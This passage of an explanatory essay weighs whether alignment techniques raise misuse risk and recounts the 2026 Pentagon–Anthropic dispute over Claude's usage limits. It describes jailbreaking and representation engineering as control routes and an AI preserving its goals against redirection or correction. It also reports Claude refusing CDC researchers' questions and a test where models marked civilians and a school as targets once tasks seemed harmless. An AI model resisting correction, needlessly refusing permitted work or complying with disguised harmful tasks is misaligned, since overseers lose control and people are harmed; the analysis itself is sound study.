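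The other group is representation engineering. Researchers train a separate program to recognize, from a model's internal activity, what information the model is representing. They can then insert their own representations to make the model more or less honest, or more or less inclined to seek power. Such precise control would be very useful to a malicious designer.

The danger also depends on who can use each technique. Anyone who can prompt a model can try to jailbreak it. Retraining a model with RLHF requires at least a service that lets customers fine-tune it. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, which for now only its designers have, unless they publish the weights or someone steals them. Publishing the weights gives everyone nearly the same power over the model as its designers.

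Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see designers as the more direct danger. GPT-4 would refuse harmful requests even from its designers, but they could always retrain it. Safety would then depend on the designers' good character or on someone supervising them, and a government that wanted to misuse the system could coerce them.

The evidence on users is less clear. Two early studies compared people who planned a biological attack using only the internet with people who also had a language model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite 2025 reports from AI companies as evidence that models had since become more useful for such work. Making a weapon still takes laboratory skills and equipment that many would-be attackers lack, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that AGI would by definition overcome this obstacle, because groups of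 very capable people can already do the work.

An AGI might also refuse to take part in misuse. If its designers gave it the goal of resisting misuse, its superior abilities would help it succeed. But customers usually want an assistant that does what they ask, and some safety research has a similar aim. For example, people can correct a corrigible AI's goals after building it. This is a valuable protection against misalignment, but it also allows whoever gains control of the AI to give it worse goals.

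They think it likely that some influential alignment techniques, to the extent that they work, increase the chance of catastrophic misuse, but they don't estimate by how much. Their best evidence is that the techniques give people finer control, and that the paper introducing one of them, Constitutional AI, acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". They admit that the step from finer control of today's chatbots to the misuse of AGI is much more speculative.

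### A model with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how the two risks combine. Let p be the probability that an AGI is aligned with its principal, t the probability of a catastrophe if it isn't, and m the probability of catastrophic misuse if it is. The total risk is

(1 − p)t + pm.

Raising p changes the total risk by the increase in p times (m − t), so more alignment reduces the risk only when m is less than t.

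Suppose that t is 0.3 and that a new method raises p from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Misuse risk if aligned (m) | Total risk when p = 0.5 | Total risk when p = 0.9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.39 | +0.04 |

If the principal is an organization that answers to courts and voters, m might be 0.1, and the method cuts the total risk from 0.20 to 0.12. If the principal is a ruler whom nobody can restrain, m might be 0.4, and the same method raises the total risk from 0.35 to 0.39. The method makes the AGI just as likely to do what its principal wants in both cases, but the value of the work differs because m depends on who adopts it.

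### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that nobody can misuse an AGI that isn't aligned. If some misuse would happen anyway, the formula makes alignment look worse than it is. This matters in a related dispute, in which Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that alignment is likely to do more harm than good because it makes AI easier for malicious people to control. He was responding to a proposal for language agents, which are AI systems that use a language model to plan and act. Yum listed benefits of developing aligned language agents, such as better cancer detection, and harms, such as cyberattacks and wider surveillance, and judged that the harms outweighed the benefits.

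In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini replies that Yum made the wrong comparison. Surveillance and cancer detection depend on advances in computer vision and language models that will probably happen with or without better alignment, so Yum should have compared how likely each result is with better alignment and without it. Kirk-Giannini has a stake in the answer as one of the two philosophers who proposed the strategy Yum criticized, but anyone can check the reasoning.

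To include this reply in the formula, suppose that an AGI that isn't fully aligned still has a 0.15 chance of serving someone's catastrophic plan, in addition to the 0.3 chance of a takeover. If only one of the two catastrophes can happen, the risk without alignment is 0.45. With m at 0.4, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 now reduces the total risk from 0.425 to 0.405, so an adopter who made alignment research harmful under the original assumptions no longer does.

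Kirk-Giannini also objects that Yum's list of bad results omits a catastrophe from misaligned AI, which is the main thing alignment should prevent. Yum's examples of misalignment were mostly harmless, such as translation software that mangles a name. If misaligned AGI would be no worse than that, t would be close to zero and alignment would hardly be worth any added risk of misuse. But people who worry about a takeover fear agents that competently pursue unintended goals, and the failures of simple software are poor evidence about such agents.

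The formula also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. Someone who thinks a takeover would be twice as bad as misuse should give it twice the weight. Alignment then helps even at m = 0.4, reducing the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.42, measured in misuse catastrophes. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be worse than extinction should adjust the weights the other way.

If Friederich is right that aligned AGI remains dangerous for as long as it exists, the total risk of misuse also grows over time. A constant 1 per cent chance of catastrophic misuse each year adds up to about 10 per cent over ten years and 39 per cent over fifty. These are close to the two values of m in the example, so the same principal could look acceptable to someone planning for ten years but not to someone planning for fifty. The yearly risk may not stay constant, since better institutions could reduce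 it and a bad ruler could raise it.

A new method may change both p and m. Suppose it raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 but gives the principal such fine control that m rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The total risk rises from 0.20 to 0.21, even though m is still below t. The rule about m and t works only if the method leaves m unchanged, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are concerned that current techniques may change it.

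The formula also leaves out the possibility that a company decides not to deploy the AGI. Guest and colleagues warn of a "dangerous valley", much like Krueger's "ditch of danger", where partial success at alignment tempts a company to release a system too soon. If a company would keep the system switched off at p = 0.5 but release it at p = 0.9, the method raises society's risk from roughly zero to 0.12, even with m at 0.1. They also warn that alignment work can create a false sense of security. A company may release a system because it believes p is 0.9 when p is actually 0.5.

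The formula isn't enough to decide whether alignment research is worth doing, because nobody knows the real values of p, t or m, and there may be many AGIs with different principals, some of whom restrain one another. It is still useful for identifying which disagreements matter. For example, someone who says that alignment is good because takeovers are dangerous has given a reason to think that t is high, but still needs to address m.

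### What researchers and governments could do

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't conclude that researchers should give up on alignment. Even if alignment techniques always increased the risk of misuse, they could reduce the risk of a takeover by more. Guest and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect that governments and funders can reduce the problems enough to make support for alignment highly beneficial.

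Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see robustness research as a good candidate for easing the tradeoff. It aims to keep an AI's behaviour stable under unfamiliar or hostile inputs, without choosing what that behaviour should be. A robust model would be harder for users to jailbreak, but robustness doesn't prevent misuse by the model's own principal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a perfectly robust system would also keep any goals its designers had chosen badly. The same is true of goals chosen with bad intentions, so robustness could help a dictator keep opponents from redirecting his AI.

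Governance can often reduce both risks. Developers who fear losing a race have a reason to neglect both misalignment and misuse, so slowing the race should help with both. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also suggest outside risk assessments before companies release a system, clearer liability for harm, and rules requiring sellers of computing power to identify their customers. In the example with m at 0.4 and p at 0.9, governance that halved m would reduce the total risk from 0.39 to 0.21, a larger reduction than the new alignment method achieved in any row of the table.

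To keep powerful AI away from malicious principals, Guest and colleagues recommend licences for developers, limits on access to very large computing clusters, and better protection of model weights. Developers can still offer a model to the public through a website without releasing its weights. These restrictions leave fewer possible principals but make the remaining ones more powerful, a concern Guest and colleagues acknowledge about the computing limits. Publishing a model's weights lets more people misuse it, but also lets independent researchers study it and prevents a few companies from holding all the power.

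Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want technical alignment papers to include a short dual-use assessment of whether the technique makes it easier for irresponsible or malicious people to misuse AI. This is narrower than the general impact statements that Ball and Hackemann discuss, and could be more useful for that reason. A good assessment would cover who could use the method, what access they would need, and whether it gives a single principal finer control. But the Constitutional AI paper included a frank warning of this kind, and its method is now a standard one. An assessment is more likely to make a difference if somebody acts on it before the work is finished.

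Guest and colleagues suggest that funders ask applicants to explain in detail how a project reduces risk, and have critics look for weaknesses in the explanation. They also suggest sharing some findings that could speed up dangerous capabilities only with people who work on safeguards, although they warn that secrecy makes research harder to check and will often be the wrong choice. They don't propose restricted sharing as a remedy for bad principals.

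Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also want companies to test for misuse by people who design or steal a model, as well as by ordinary users. Testing only for jailbreaks leaves out misuse by the model's owners.

Their most ambitious proposal is a research programme they call "worst-case AI safety", which would look for ways to prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over an AI's behaviour. One possibility is to give AI systems goals with clear limits, so that they have less reason to gather power. Another is to use an AI's tendency to preserve its goals. Researchers usually regard this tendency as dangerous, but it might also stop a new owner from redirecting the AI. The approach could easily go wrong, because the same tendency may stop the AI's designers from correcting bad goals.

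Companies are unlikely to pay for much of this research, because they already have good commercial reasons to make AI do what its owner wants, and an AI that resists new orders is harder to sell. Guest and colleagues advise institutions that act in the public interest, including governments, to concentrate on safety work that companies neglect. This research fits that description well, although a government may also be the principal that it would restrain.

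## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A model's developer and its customer may each expect to control it. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over this in February 2026, when the US military was already using Anthropic's Claude models, and the dispute went to two federal courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Many come from Anthropic's declarations, which the government did not rebut and no trial tested.

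### From supplier to "supply chain risk"

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting a weapon choose and attack its targets without a human decision.

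In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract terms by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December to March.

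Hegseth's January strategy extended the demand to every AI supplier and gave officials 180 days to write it into contracts. It also called for the Department of War to be using the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation" among the "blockers" that staff should eliminate, and set up a board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by speed of adoption instead of reliability. That is slightly unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", but he set no reliability standard for models.

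On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Using the Act would have meant declaring the company essential to national security. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

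President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology 73 minutes before the deadline, and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

The formal determination, dated 3 March, relied on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

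### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic went to two courts because Hegseth had used two procurement laws. One of the laws, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism.

By then the government had largely abandoned Michael's technical case. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or alter a model the Pentagon has deployed, and the model doesn't change on its own. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of what Michael had called the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

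The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never touched a deployed model.

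According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the supporting evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a possible military operation would break its terms. Lin had found weaker evidence in what appear to be the same incidents. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had mentioned the operation to a software vendor. Before the Pentagon acted, Amodei told it that the company had no objection.

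Both rulings can stand because the laws differ, but the judges also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit's majority found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent under the second law too.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because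 it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, however. The request was still pending in late November.

### OpenAI's limits and the position in December

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival that had just replaced his company.

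OpenAI published a statement of principles on 8 July, the last of Hegseth's 180 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the limits OpenAI says are in its contracts. They rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions. The first two are very close to the limits Anthropic had refused to drop.

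The Pentagon may have accepted limits from OpenAI that it wouldn't accept from Anthropic. Or the contracts may differ in ways a short summary can't show. One might prohibit only what the law already prohibits, for instance, or let the Pentagon decide what counts as "mass" surveillance. The difference matters a lot, because a limit that only the customer interprets gives the supplier almost no control.

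Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from who had never raised such concerns. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the first deployments of advanced models tuned for the military. Michael said about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic and the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (Claims Journal, 2026).

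On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are broader than the two in dispute in February. In October Anthropic had announced rules against using Claude to build targeting software or weaponize drones, so the two sides may now disagree more than they did in February.

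Other parts of the government have kept working with the company. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model, which finds security flaws in software. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened a newer version to vetted cybersecurity teams across the American public sector. Some participants in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws in four months, though Anthropic did not publish how many were serious or how many had been fixed.

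At the start of December, Lin's injunction still blocked the broader measures, but the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act remained in force. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its contracts while other public bodies used Anthropic's models to look for security flaws in their software.

### Who should decide what is allowed

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can rewrite Anthropic's terms of service. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to conduct a war, and that a vendor that can withhold a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, likewise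 wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

Michael testified, for example, that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as a concession, but no commander would want to make that call during an attack. Chauncey Starr's division of labour between measuring a risk and deciding how much of it is acceptable also supports the Pentagon's case, because Anthropic was arguably doing both.

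Anthropic wanted less than the "veto power" over operations that Hegseth accused it of seeking. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that a mistake could be very grave. A use can be lawful even if Claude cannot do it reliably. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to.

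The reliability argument depends on the state of the technology, and would no longer apply if a future Claude were reliable enough. The Pentagon also tests each model before approving it, so it doesn't have to take the company's word. But that reply is less convincing because the Pentagon's own strategy treats testing as an obstacle.

The argument about surveillance is different, because a more reliable Claude would make mass surveillance easier. Anthropic was relying on a political judgement here, and the complaint that nobody elected Amodei is stronger. But a company doesn't usually need voters' permission to refuse a sale, and the Pentagon could buy from other companies.

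A stricter critic would object that a company that markets itself on safety should not supply a military at all. Norbert Wiener took roughly that position when he withheld his paper from a missile engineer. Someone who agrees with him would care less about the two uses Anthropic prohibited than about everything it permitted. CNBC reported that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war, and Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that the military also used them in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

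The availability of other suppliers doesn't justify Anthropic's choice to supply Claude for intelligence and cyber operations but refuse two other uses. Most of the Pentagon's classified work did move within seven months, which supports the defense that it would have found another supplier anyway. But if that excuses the uses Anthropic accepted, it would also excuse the two it refused, since other companies could have taken those on as well. Anthropic's position needs a moral difference between the uses.

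### Gregory's argument about coercion

Michael Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, sees the dispute as part of a wider pattern. In *From oversight to coercion*, a June 2026 essay in the Miami Herald, he argues that authoritarian governments often control technology by discrediting protections rather than through direct censorship. His example is Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI". He writes that the order made ethical safeguards harder to keep by attaching a political label to them, even though it did not change what companies could do with their products.

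Companies then face a prisoner's dilemma. If one keeps its safeguards and a rival drops them, the rival gets the contracts. Each therefore drops them, although both might prefer that neither did. Gregory thinks the government's incentives keep companies in this dilemma. Over time, "safety" comes to mean the state's ability to control a system rather than the protection of the public, even if the people on safety teams work honestly. He concludes that giving governments more power to regulate AI won't necessarily protect citizens.

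The court record supports him on coercion. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth at most $200 million by refusing the Pentagon's terms. After the designation, it estimated that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Even $2 billion would be ten times the contract's maximum value. The government therefore made refusal far more expensive than losing the contract alone. This holds on either court's account of the motive, since the D.C. Circuit's majority also thought the designation was a response to Anthropic's insistence on its limits.

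Officials and judges also used safety researchers' concerns against Anthropic, a company known for raising them. In his memo, Michael warned of manipulation, hidden biases and a model whose behaviour drifts. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's statements about the threats from advanced AI when it urged the court not to rehear the case. If publishing a technology's risks helps the government exclude the company that makes it, other companies have a reason to publish less.

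The prisoner's dilemma fits less well, because it requires each company to gain by dropping its safeguards whatever the other does. Anthropic kept two of its safeguards although it knew the Pentagon could turn to rivals, which suggests that it valued them, or the reputation they brought, more than the contract. If OpenAI has described its contracts accurately, it won the work without giving up similar limits. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, so the refusal did not ruin it, though a smaller company might not have survived.

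The disputed safeguards were terms in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them or of seeing whether the Pentagon complied. Gregory makes an important error in describing them as built into the products. He also connects the clash with Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. The new policy took effect the day Amodei met Hegseth, but Holden Karnofsky had been pushing for it for about a year.

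The case doesn't fully support his conclusion about regulation. Hegseth used procurement laws aimed at sabotage, which he could have used even if no government had ever regulated AI safety. The case is a good reason to worry about laws that let officials punish a company first and justify it later. A law passed after public debate that specified which military uses of AI are acceptable might have left the Pentagon and Anthropic with less to decide for themselves.

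### Whether any alignment method failed

Nothing in the court record shows that an alignment method failed in military use. Anthropic reports that its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. The military kept using Claude in wartime after the ban, which suggests that officers found it useful, although it would have been hard to replace quickly. The commercial model that refused some of the CDC's requests was following precautions meant for the general public, so the mistake was giving a specialist agency the wrong version.

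A test published in November is better evidence. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that the evaluation firm Vals AI asked leading models to mark military targets in simulated drone footage and real satellite photographs. Most of them did, and Anthropic's were among the most willing. Claude Opus 5.5 marked civilians and ambulances, and in photographs of one Iranian town it marked a school in 69 per cent of its responses. Models that initially refused often complied once the researchers made the task seem harmless. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable".

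These results support what Amodei had told the Pentagon about Claude's reliability. They also show that his company's training did little to stop its commercial models from attempting the task. It is less clear whether the training method failed. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 had marked a target in 6 per cent of its responses to satellite photographs, compared with 92 per cent for Opus 5.5. The researchers link the increase to a new version of Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave. The new version dropped an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. If they are right, the method trained the model to follow the new principles quite closely, and the problem lies in the principles Anthropic wrote. This explanation is plausible but not established, because much else will have changed between the two models.

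### What the refusal was evidence of

Amodei publicly refused two days after Hegseth had spelled out the consequences. His refusal is therefore better evidence of sincerity than the same position in December, when holding it required little sacrifice. Similarly, an organization gives better evidence of sincerity by making sacrifices to adopt a method than by using a label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of refusing under such a threat is 0.8 for a company that believes in its limits and 0.2 for one that only wants the reputation. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that the company was sincere should then be 80 per cent confident after it refuses.

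Hegseth's explanation was "corporate virtue-signaling". A reader who thinks Anthropic expected to win in court, or to gain more from other customers than it lost at the Pentagon, would raise the 0.2 and end up less confident.

In either case, the refusal is evidence about only two limits. Anthropic had agreed to give up most of the others, and it dropped its pledge to pause in the same week, so the refusal shows little about how it would treat other safety commitments. The refusal is also only indirect evidence that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Amodei had seen the company's tests and accepted a large loss rather than ignore them, but an outsider would still want to see them.

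OpenAI's limits are harder to interpret. The company suffered no visible harm for stating them, which makes them weak evidence of sincerity but isn't itself evidence of insincerity.

### Whose intentions the model follows

In January Hegseth told his staff to accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. By March his department was treating possible hidden biases in Claude as an "unacceptable national security threat". Alignment researchers would class both as doubts about whether a model will do what it should. The department seems to have distinguished them by who was responsible, and to have been willing to tolerate a model's mistakes but not behaviour that reflected the wishes of a supplier it distrusted.

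That is a coherent position, and researchers would recognize it as a dispute about who the principal is. Lin's order describes Anthropic's alignment techniques as ways of making Claude "more reliably follow human values and intentions", without specifying whose. The D.C. Circuit's majority partly answered this when it accepted that Anthropic's training could make Claude unreliable for the Pentagon. On that reasoning, successful alignment with the developer can be a security risk to the customer. It doesn't follow that Hegseth had this in mind when he wrote the January memo.

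The Pentagon gained influence over which values its suppliers train into the models it buys, first by replacing Claude with models tuned for its own purposes and then by winning in the D.C. Circuit. It did not gain control of any alignment method. Anthropic still decides how to train Claude, and its rivals already had similar techniques. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the law against other domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Unless the full court reverses the ruling, a developer that wants defence work has a reason to drop such restrictions and train its models to refuse the Pentagon less often.
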